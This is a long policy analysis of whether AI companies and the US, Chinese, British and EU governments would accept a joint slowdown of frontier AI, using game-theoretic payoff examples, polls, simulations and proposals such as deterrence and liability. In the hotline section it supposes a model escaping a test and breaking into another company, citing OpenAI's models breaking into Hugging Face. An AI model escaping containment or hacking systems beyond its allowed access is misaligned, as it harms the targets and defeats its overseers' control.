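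How much this matters depends on who controls the company. At Anthropic, public shareholders will have almost no control, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else. Investors therefore could not easily overrule a decision to slow down, but they could refuse to invest more, and a company that spends so much on computing can't ignore that.

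Hassabis is in a weaker position to commit his company. By September he chaired Google DeepMind and was chief scientist of its parent, Alphabet, so a promise from him would not necessarily bind Alphabet.

### How the companies differ

| Company | Signs of a preference for joint restraint | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei's remarks at Davos and his essay; official support for the July statement | It is ahead, and it continues to train stronger models |
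| OpenAI | Altman's endorsement after the breach; official support for the July statement; a delayed share offering | It released Astra and then a successor |
| Google | Hassabis's answer at Davos, his July proposal and his endorsement | He may not speak for Alphabet |
| Meta | Its chief AI scientist and dozens of staff signed the July statement | Its head was not among the four who backed pacing on 12 September |
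| SpaceXAI | Musk's "Dario is right" | Its staff were conspicuously missing in July, and Musk named no terms |
| Chinese developers | No comparable public statements | They are behind, so a freeze would favor their rivals |

The evidence for a stag hunt is strongest for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose leaders called for coordination before the events of the summer. OpenAI's leaders seem to have moved in the same direction more recently. At Meta, the best evidence comes from Zhao, who signed the July statement and commented that society might not be ready for the speed of AI progress. A three-word post is too little evidence to classify SpaceXAI.

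Chinese developers' preferences are the hardest to judge. Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was having the same kind of moment in September, but their silence doesn't show that they would refuse a slowdown, and American companies had not made them an offer they could verify. They do have a reason to refuse, because they are catching up, partly with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A slowdown that kept everyone in place would leave them permanently second. They would have more reason to accept a ceiling that let them catch up before it stopped them, but that is the outcome Amodei most wants to avoid.

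## Do the United States, China and other governments prefer joint restraint?

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly offered to slow AI development if the other does. American leaders talk mostly about winning, while Chinese leaders talk mostly about cooperation and human control. This contrast is weaker evidence of their preferences than it looks, because a state that is behind has reason to call for cooperation whatever it prefers. As with the companies, the question is whether each government would hold back if it were sure the other had.

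### The United States

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for pacing, President Trump played down the idea and said that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The next day he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, September 2026). After meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, later that month, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

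In October Trump announced a task force on AI, led by the director of national intelligence. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, November 2026).

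The September remarks correspond to two terms in the two-developer example. If the winner takes nearly everything, s is close to 1, and if the danger is a hoax, q_d is close to 0. Anyone with those beliefs races even when certain that the rival has stopped. The remark about guardrails instead expresses a fear of falling behind. That fear concerns S, the payoff from holding back alone, and assurance can reduce it. But this is only one remark, and Trump rejected robust regulation later the same month.

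Wanting to stay ahead doesn't rule out joint restraint, since a freeze would also keep the United States ahead. In the earlier example with unequal benefits, the leader was the party that would keep to a slowdown. The administration draws a different conclusion. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using was for American companies to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

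Official policy also gives priority to leadership. In June Trump signed an executive order on AI security, partly to ensure that the country "remains the global leader in AI innovation", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The September accord with AI companies does not limit any company's speed. Trump compared it to "a constitution". Basu reports that he vowed the same day not to "stifle" AI, and that he increasingly treats American dominance in it as central to his legacy.

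No federal law has filled the gap. In November Amodei was still offering "an early outline" of what a law on frontier AI might contain. A president who wanted to offer China a joint slowdown would therefore have no ready-made law for imposing it on American companies.

The government can still act quickly when it sees a danger. In June it froze access to Anthropic's strongest models in response to a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The freeze did not limit the pace of research.

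Export controls are the most consistent part of American policy. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centers. Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy under license was still the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip.

Such controls make sense in either game. They help a country that wants to win, but, as Amodei argued at Davos, they also make restraint less risky for a country that fears a Chinese sprint. However, they complicate verification, because the more chips China makes for itself, the less inspectors can learn from foreign suppliers' sales records. Bessent noted that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry.

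The administration is also divided. Bessent voiced disagreements with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, though he later played them down. Bessent also leads talks with China about dangers that the president has called a hoax. A Chinese official who asked what the United States would do in return for Chinese restraint could get different answers from Bessent, Lutnick and the president.

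### China

Xi's public position has been more consistent. At the White House on 24 September, he said that the two countries compete in AI but have more reason to cooperate, and that they should not guard against each other. He also called for joint efforts to prevent misuse and for continued human control of the technology, according to *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈*, a report by Li and Yan (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua. In Shenzhen, he again asked for coordination to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, another Xinhua report, by Yang and Wang (2026). He does not propose a limit on how capable AI may become or how fast it may advance in either report.

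Chinese officials reacted angrily to Amodei's plan to slow AI development. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. But the plan was not an offer of equal restraint. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that it also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. A government could reject that package and still accept a slowdown on equal terms.

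Other official statements show concern about safety. In a recent article, the head of China's Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI's security risks. A 2024 governance framework from a Chinese standards committee went further and listed the possibility of AI one day seeking power and trying to take control from humans.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to undergo a security assessment before they offer certain services to the public. The measures deal largely with content and data, so they don't restrain a company that trains a powerful model and keeps it private. But they do show that the government can make its companies wait, which matters because other governments have little reason to rely on a promise of restraint that China can't carry out.

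China's investment in AI suggests that it does not prefer joint restraint. The "AI Plus" plan that its State Council issued in 2025 aims for more than 90% adoption of AI-equipped devices and agents by 2030. A national AI fund set up the same year has about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. That is an eighth of what Anthropic raised in May 2026, though Chinese companies invest far more than the fund.

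China presents itself abroad as a leader in open-source AI and calls for a governance framework that includes developing countries. In July it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese state media and commentators claimed that the United States had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. If Chinese leaders believe that, they have less reason to accept a freeze.

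Chinese scholars have discussed the idea of a conditional pause directly. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by five researchers at its institute for AI governance, recognises that Anthropic's June proposal would need verified participation from both the United States and China. The researchers doubt that it could work, for several reasons:

- Companies could announce a slowdown and carry on in private data centers, and no independent body exists to check them.
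- Models change within weeks or months, so the technology could go through several generations before negotiators finished an agreement.
- Thousands of smaller companies, academic laboratories and open-source developers would remain outside it.
- American companies are moving their models onto classified military networks, where outsiders can see even less.

They also suspect a commercial motive, because Anthropic filed for a share offering three days before publishing the proposal. They add that the company's rules on military use mainly protect Americans, and that it reportedly sent engineers to help an American intelligence agency with offensive hacking.

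The first and last objections are what a stag-hunt player without assurance would say. The third is weaker, because a small laboratory can't assemble the thousands of chips that a frontier training run needs. The researchers' broadest claim is that "no state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities". This sounds like a prisoner's dilemma, but they don't discuss what China would do if it could verify that the United States had stopped. They suggest that companies can't solve the problem without state enforcement. Their commentary is useful evidence of how informed people in China see the proposal, but it isn't government policy.

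### Is it a race to superintelligence?

The Fudan commentary gives much space to Americans who doubt that AI will soon improve itself without human help. If Chinese leaders share that doubt, they may see an ordinary contest over products, chips and influence. Their game would then be neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma, because a mutual slowdown would gain them nothing. In the two-developer example, joint restraint and a joint race are each worth 0.5 when every risk is close to zero.

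It is hard to tell from public statements what China's leaders believe about AI. When Xi Jinping speaks of human control, he could have in mind a runaway superintelligence or just drones and chatbots. China's AI Plus plan focuses on spreading AI through the economy, but a government could pursue such a plan publicly while secretly supporting a more ambitious program.

Trump has told the federal government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage, so an American official who mentions a superintelligence dialogue may mean a discussion of ordinary AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that in November Trump said he and Xi had talked about superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed a definition. If one side takes the word to mean a system that could overpower every army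 and the other takes it to mean better software, they will value the same promise very differently.

### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. In May they agreed to aim for a relationship of "strategic stability", which helped make their governments' discussion of AI more pragmatic, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). More specific steps followed in the autumn.

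| Date | Step | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| 23–25 September, Washington | A regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents | What counts as an incident and what follows a report |
| 10 November, Bessent's speech | A plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release | How much either side would reveal |
| 19 November, Shenzhen | According to Bessent, an agreement that humans must be involved in any major military action | How anyone would check |

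The United States and China described their September agreement in nearly identical terms. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, and the main difference is that the American one has "super intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces.

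Their accounts of Shenzhen differ more. Bessent called the understanding on military decisions one of the trip's main achievements, and BigGo Finance reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but Yang and Wang's report for Xinhua mentions neither. The military understanding would restrict only how armies use AI, not how fast either country develops it.

Amodei's September essay, as ABC News reports, ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty, which gives a way to judge how far these steps go. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and a still harder one would limit how fast AI improves itself. Exchanging test methods falls short of requiring tests. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development,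 so the two countries have not begun work on the kind of agreement that would resolve a stag hunt.

### What does a hotline assure?

A hotline can keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese company, much as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. A quick message over the hotline could explain what had happened and help the company contain the breach. Both governments would benefit from this, whatever they think about slowing AI development.

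Even this limited purpose requires some trust. A government that had launched a deliberate attack could also call it an accident, so the message would need evidence, such as logs from the model's developer. The other government must also be willing to answer. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis.

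Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

A hotline gives almost no assurance about restraint, because each side decides what to report. In the earlier formula for inspections, silence raises trust only if a secret project would probably have caused an alarm. A government hiding such a project would not report it, so d, the chance of an alarm, is close to zero. If the other side was 50% confident of that government's restraint before the hotline opened, it should still be about 50% confident after a year of silence.

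A hotline could even make joint restraint slightly harder, by making the race safer. In the two-developer example, suppose it reduced the risk of a joint race from 50% to 45% and the risk of racing alone from 40% to 36%. The trust threshold would rise from 56% to about 75%, because each side would have less to fear from racing. A hotline would still be worth having, since the two countries are racing now and any reduction in the danger is valuable. But it would be a step towards a slowdown only if it led to something more. Regular contact between the officials who run it might do that, for example by helping them agree on what a frontier model is.

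### Britain and other states

Britain has proposed the broadest new agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, November 2026). It would cover four subjects:

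- human oversight of AI
- disclosure of risks and incidents
- independent checks
- beneficial use

Independent checks could provide assurance if they let one country see what another's developers were doing. The list does not include a limit on capabilities or speed, although a rule that humans must direct AI's improvement could become one. A parliamentary committee asked for a British AI law in September, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, December 2026). A player in a stag hunt waits when it doubts the others, but Britain's waiting may also reflect a wish to attract AI companies.

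The European Union is trying to catch up. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November that Europe planned seven very large computing centers for about €30 billion (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness...*, November 2026). The EU's envoy for industrial AI wants Europe to have 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030. A freeze at today's levels would prevent that, so the EU, like China, would probably prefer a common ceiling to a freeze.

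Most other countries have no frontier developer. They would suffer in a catastrophe but have little chance of winning the race, so they have good reason to want the leaders to slow down. For the same reason, their support reveals little about whether the leaders would comply. Support from places that make essential equipment, such as Taiwan with its chip factories, matters more because a slowdown would be much easier to verify with their help.

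### What does the public want?

Most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly. In a poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). In September, 73% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026).

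The 64% figure measures support for a slower pace of AI development, but it doesn't show how many people would make that support conditional on China. One person may want the United States to slow down whatever China does, another may want it to slow down only if China does too, and a third may dislike the pace but fear a Chinese lead more. All three could say that AI is developing too fast, although only the second has the preferences of a stag hunt. A poll would have to offer these choices separately to distinguish them.

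In a survey of 32 countries, Ipsos found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous (*Global Attitudes on AI 2026*). Asian governments may therefore face less public pressure to slow down, though a regional pattern is weak evidence about any one country.

### What happens when people play the race?

Role-playing exercises provide weak evidence about how people behave in an AI race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players acted as governments, such as the United States and China, or as companies, such as Google and Baidu, and tried to develop AI powerful enough to transform society. An outside specialist then interviewed the three senior facilitators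 about what they had seen in almost 200 hours of play.

Cooperation was hard and usually came only when governments imposed it. Deception was common even after players agreed to slow down and focus on safety. Companies emphasised safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Players usually formed national blocs, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Yet good outcomes almost always required coordination between players with strong incentives to compete.

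The facilitators came to think that the best outcomes often require agreements in which each side guarantees the other's autonomy. This fits the earlier finding that fear of losing raises the trust threshold. A credible guarantee could lower it, although a state with a decisive advantage might not keep its word.

The exercise has serious limits as evidence about real governments. The findings are the recollections of three people who ran the game and helped to write the study. One purpose of the game is to make players aware of catastrophic risks, so its designers had reason to build in a dangerous race. The players had nothing at stake, and the facilitators noticed that even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. Deception after an agreement is also ambiguous, because a player may cheat either because it prefers to win or because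 it expects the others to cheat.

### Which game is each government playing?

The evidence fits an American preference for winning better than it fits a stag hunt. Trump has treated leadership as the goal and the worst dangers as exaggerated, and the government has kept tightening export controls while talking to China. Trump's remark about guardrails and Bessent's interest in shared risks make this reading less certain. The American position could also change with events or a new president, which would make an American promise harder to rely on.

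The evidence on China does not clearly fit either pattern. Chinese leaders ask for cooperation and speak seriously about human control of AI, but they have not offered to limit their own development. They may not see a race to superintelligence, and would then have little reason to slow down. If they do see one, they have a reason to reject any freeze that would keep them behind the United States.

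Britain's proposal is consistent with a preference for joint limits, though Britain has little frontier AI development of its own to restrain. The EU's plans are consistent with wanting to catch up.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could learn more about each other's preferences by discussing an exchange in which each country would let the other verify one specific limit. If a government refused an equal deal with reliable checks, that would be the strongest evidence so far that it would rather win the AI race than accept joint restraint, though refusing a one-sided deal would reveal little.

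## What is needed when one party would still race?

If one party would race whatever the others did, trust can't produce joint restraint. The other parties have to race too, or accept falling behind, until something changes what the unwilling party expects to gain. Several measures could do this, but many would only turn that party's game into a stag hunt, where it would hold back only if it expected the others to, so the parties would still need assurance.

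### One unwilling party

In a variant of the earlier two-developer example, the developers disagree only about the risk of catastrophe from racing alone. Developer A thinks it is 40%, and developer B thinks it is 20%. Each developer's payoffs below are based on its own estimate.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 0.475, B 0.475 | A 0.18, B 0.56 |
| A races | A 0.42, B 0.24 | A 0.25, B 0.25 |

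B does better by racing whether A holds back (0.56 against 0.475) or races (0.25 against 0.24). A would hold back if B did, but it can expect B to race, so it races too and gets 0.25 instead of 0.18. Each gets about half of what it would have got if both had held back.

Better information about B's preferences doesn't help. A holds back only if it is at least 56% sure that B will too. If A mistakenly put that chance at 70%, it would hold back, and learning B's true preferences would make it race.

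Information about B's actions can help if it arrives in time for A to respond. Suppose A holds back but will resume racing as soon as it detects B racing, so that both race. If the chance of timely detection is above about 27%, B gains nothing on average by racing. A's threat is credible because A prefers the 0.25 it gets in a joint race to the 0.18 it gets if it keeps holding back while B races.

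More generally, B's game becomes a stag hunt if its payoff from racing alone falls by more than 0.085. With a penalty of 0.1 for racing alone, B still has to be 40% sure that A will hold back before it does so itself, and A has to be 56% sure of the same about B. But if both face a penalty of 0.1 for racing at all, a joint race is worth only 0.15 to each. Each then does better by holding back whatever the other does, so neither needs to trust the other.

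### Rules for every domestic developer

A government can impose this general kind of penalty on all the companies within its reach. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four ways to do this.

| Rule | How auditors would check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary pause, with all computing power serving customers | Confirm that the customers are real and outside the company | Companies could stockpile training data for later |
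| At least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | Check the split and the publications | Companies may keep their best methods out of research they have to publish |
| AI research may use only models at least nine months old | Judge which uses count as AI research | The boundary is hard to draw |
| A ceiling on risk, for example 1% a month | Estimate each company's risk from inside it | Companies may put pressure on the assessors, and a government could abuse the system |

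The publication requirement changes payoffs directly. A company that used its safety allocation to make its models more capable would pay the whole cost and share the results with every competitor, so auditors would have less need to decide whether an experiment was really about safety.

The project considers the risk ceiling the best of the four if a government can run it well, partly because it would slow development most in the late stages, when AI is most dangerous and most useful for safety research. But Gan finds that this timing can increase global risk if a foreign follower keeps racing. In Gan's simulation, a risk ceiling lowers the chance of a catastrophe from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, but raises the global chance from 80% to 97%, because the follower can catch up when both programs are highly capable. Requiring older models for research raises the global chance to 87%.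 Fixed shares of 5% for capability research and 25% for safety lower it to 41%.

These figures depend on an illustrative scenario in which the follower learns about safety at half the leader's speed. The AI Futures Project would let the government relax the ceiling if China accelerated, which should limit the problem. Still, the rule that works best when it binds every company may be a bad one when it doesn't bind an important rival.

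### Penalties, rewards and liability

In their 2020 model, Han and colleagues compare penalties that slow unsafe developers, such as refusing to collaborate, with rewards that speed up safe ones, such as sharing knowledge or staff. Both also slow the developer that uses them.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, so that taking them is risk dominant only when the risk of disaster is above 78%. Punishers who bring both sides to a halt lower that threshold to 33%. Rewarders lower it to 44% if they add 3 to a safe partner's speed and lose 1.5 from their own, but they don't lower it if they lose as much speed as their partner gains.

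Han and colleagues recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and penalties when it is clearly high. The case for penalties is stronger when the danger is to everyone, a possibility their model leaves out.

People may respond less to penalties than these models imply. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, participants often chose the unsafe step even when it could raise their own risk of a setback to as much as 90%, and their measured attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure as well as individual risk-taking. Companies with lawyers and boards, though, probably weigh expected losses more carefully than experimental participants do.

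Liability law could make a developer pay for harm to others. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms lose only their own profits in a disaster, and note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also took society's losses into account. But a developer can't pay damages after a catastrophe that destroys it, so liability would have to work through smaller accidents or insurance bought in advance. A 30% chance of paying damages worth 0.3 would lower B's payoff from racing alone by 0.09, just enough to change its game.

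### Sharing the benefits

In the two-developer example, a lone racer takes 70% of the benefits. Suppose an agreement limits that share to 59%. For B, racing alone is then worth 0.47, slightly less than joint restraint, and holding back alone is worth 0.33, more than a joint race. B therefore holds back whatever A does. A's trust threshold also falls from 56% to 3%. Sharing the benefits has a larger effect than penalizing a lone racer because it also helps the developer that held back.

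Roussel and colleagues' formulas imply a similar effect on a laggard. In the earlier case, where the leader has an 88% chance of winning, the laggard would match a pause only if the harm from a catastrophe were at least 3.6 times the value of a safe victory. Making the winner's advantage 30% smaller lowers that threshold to 2.2 times.

A promise to divide the gains later is weak because a winner with overwhelming power could refuse to share. Rivals could instead exchange ownership stakes or build data centers together while each can still withdraw something the other needs.

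### Threats against a breakaway

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states should deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to disable any project that tries. States would use covert sabotage and cyberattacks first, and attack data centers only as a last resort. If a successful attack left B with nothing, a 16% chance of such an attack would be enough to make racing alone worth less to B than joint restraint.

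Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such a system would remain stable. If companies learned to protect their data centers against hackers, states might be able to attack them only with missiles, and a false alarm could start a war. Each side would also already have to believe that the other fears superintelligence enough to attack. Better algorithms would eventually let a project do without large data centers, so the threat could delay development but probably not stop it permanently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether states should try such a system, since racing could also lead to war.

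A threat to resume racing is much less dangerous and more believable. It should come first wherever the injured party could still catch up.

### Evidence that changes B's estimate

B's game also becomes a stag hunt if evidence raises its estimate of the risk of racing alone from 20% to just over 32%. But at 33%, B still has to be 89% sure that A will hold back. At 40%, B has to be 56% sure, the same as A. A government that is barely convinced by the evidence therefore needs very strong assurance.

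The evidence has to concern a risk that affects whether the party prefers to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma in which T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, and change it in three steps. The dangers of a joint race lower P to 1, which leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. Doubts about whether the winner could dominate its rivals then lower T to 3, the same as R. Finally, the benefits of cooperation raise R to 5, which produces a stag hunt with a trust threshold of one-third. They intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes. Even so, their conclusion depends heavily on the last step, because with R and T both at 3, any doubt about whether the other side will cooperate is a reason to race.

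*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic result. In its model, a catastrophe enters every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, so a worse catastrophe doesn't deter anyone. Something similar happens in the two-developer example if a second racer adds no danger. A party whose rival is already racing then gets half of the benefits if it races and 30% if it doesn't, and any risk reduces both by the same proportion. Evidence of danger can therefore stop a party from starting a race but give it no reason to quit while its rival is still racing.

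Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger. They cite the more than 30,000 signatures on the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration later that year, and the safety institutes that followed. These show concern, but not how any government weighs the danger against winning the race. They also predate President Trump's "hoax" remark.

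### A leader that expects to win outright

If B expected to take everything by racing alone, its payoff would be 0.8. It would then race unless a penalty exceeded 0.325 or it estimated the risk at more than 52.5%.

Dasdan points out that the danger threatens the winner too. That matters for a leader who has overlooked it, but B has already allowed for a 20% risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenge the size of the prize. Dominating a rival may take a lead of many steps in capability, not one, and the rival could steal the leader's model or attack before the lead grew that large. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the lead might grow, but the risk that no human controlled the result would grow too.

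A leader that would probably win even after a joint slowdown has less reason to hurry. If it expected 88% of the benefits, a slowdown with a 5% risk would be worth 0.84 to it, slightly more than the 0.8 from racing alone. But its rival would be left with 12%, so the rival might then be the one unwilling to slow down.

### Developers a few months behind

A deal between the leaders leaves out other companies and countries, including developers of open-weight models, and these outsiders could catch up if the leaders stopped. Each party added to the deal lowers the chance that everyone complies.

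Developers who kept racing after the leaders stopped would catch up more slowly than the current gap suggests, because the leaders would no longer be producing better models for them to imitate or steal. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is 4–8 months ahead of China, but that China would take about a year to catch up if American development halted.

In Gan's simulation, if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the global chance of catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%, compared with 27% if both sides pause. After those 12 months, the follower overtakes it. Halving the flow of ideas and models to the follower gives the leader another 2.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's own research capacity gives it 1.3. Better security therefore deserves at least as much attention as chip controls.

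An outsider that is catching up doesn't always undermine restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the firm behind develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader waits when necessary. The danger in that model depends only on the most capable firm. In practice, a developer below a safe ceiling could keep advancing, as long as it had reason to stop at that ceiling.

Open-weight models make that last condition harder to enforce, because nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it. A penalty has to deter the model's release or limit access to the computing power needed to train the model.

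### A prize that ends the game

Some opponents of a pause argue that no agreement could restrain a race to superintelligence. They reason that if the first superintelligence gave its owner permanent control, the others would have no later round in which to retaliate, and that a party that cheated could win in secret.

This is a serious objection to relying on punishment after someone has won, but a player in a stag hunt doesn't need that threat to hold back. With a trustworthy partner, A holds back even if they choose only once, because it prefers the payoff of 0.475 from holding back to the 0.42 from racing. The objection does apply to B, which would race anyway, but others can still retaliate before B wins if they detect the attempt within the response window.

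Cooperation can be an equilibrium even in a repeated game that will eventually end. In Skyrms's example, each round had a 40% chance of being the last. In AI development, however, a party that cheats can choose to end the game by winning, which makes early detection more important.

The same opponents recommend the choice with the smallest worst-case regret, which they conclude is racing. This conclusion depends on leaving catastrophe out of the regrets. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1, a world where nobody builds superintelligence is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −9. A party that holds back could lose a race it would have won, for a regret of 2. A party that builds could cause a catastrophe that restraint would have prevented, for a regret of 9, so by this rule a party should hold back.

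### Should the laggard stop first?

A party that is unlikely to win might do best by stopping before the leader does. The leader would then have less reason to rush, and the party that stopped would at least face a smaller risk of catastrophe.

The formulas of Roussel and colleagues let us test a case in which the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both parties make the same choice, the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe is as bad as a safe victory is good.

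| Outcome | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|
| Both race | −0.05 |
| The laggard stops but the leader races | −0.12 |
| Both stop | 0.12 |
| The leader stops but the laggard races | 0.26 |

If the laggard really stops, the leader gets a higher payoff by stopping too (0.88 against 0.68). Stopping first therefore raises the laggard's payoff from −0.05 to 0.12. But once the leader has stopped, the laggard could do better still by secretly restarting. The leader will therefore stop only if it can verify the laggard's stop and has time to respond to a restart, or if the laggard has made restarting difficult, for example by giving up chips.

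There are good reasons to doubt that a real laggard would go first. It may be close enough to hope for a lucky breakthrough, or think that even the second superintelligence would be worth having. It may consider its rival's victory no better than a takeover by AI. A short pause might remove much less of the danger than the model assumes. If there are several laggards, they may all have to stop. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, falling behind tended to make people less careful.

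### What a wrong diagnosis costs

If A holds back but its rival is determined to race, A gets 0.18 instead of the 0.25 it would get by racing too. If A races against a rival that would have joined it in holding back, both get 0.25 instead of 0.475. A loses 0.07 in the first case and 0.225 in the second, so attempting joint restraint is worthwhile for A if the chance that the rival is willing exceeds about 24%. This threshold would be higher if falling behind meant losing everything.

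Treating a rival that is willing to cooperate as an enemy can also turn it into one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a state that races may convince its opponent that racing is necessary. Threats of sabotage could have the same effect. But offering only reassurance to a rival like B gives it time to pull ahead.

A government that can't tell which kind of rival it faces should start with measures that work on both. Monitoring backed by a credible plan to resume development deters an unwilling party and reassures a willing one. Stronger penalties then reduce the trust needed. In the example, raising the penalty B faces for racing alone from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers B's trust threshold from 40% to 8%. A's threshold stays at 56%, so B still has to show A that the penalty is real.
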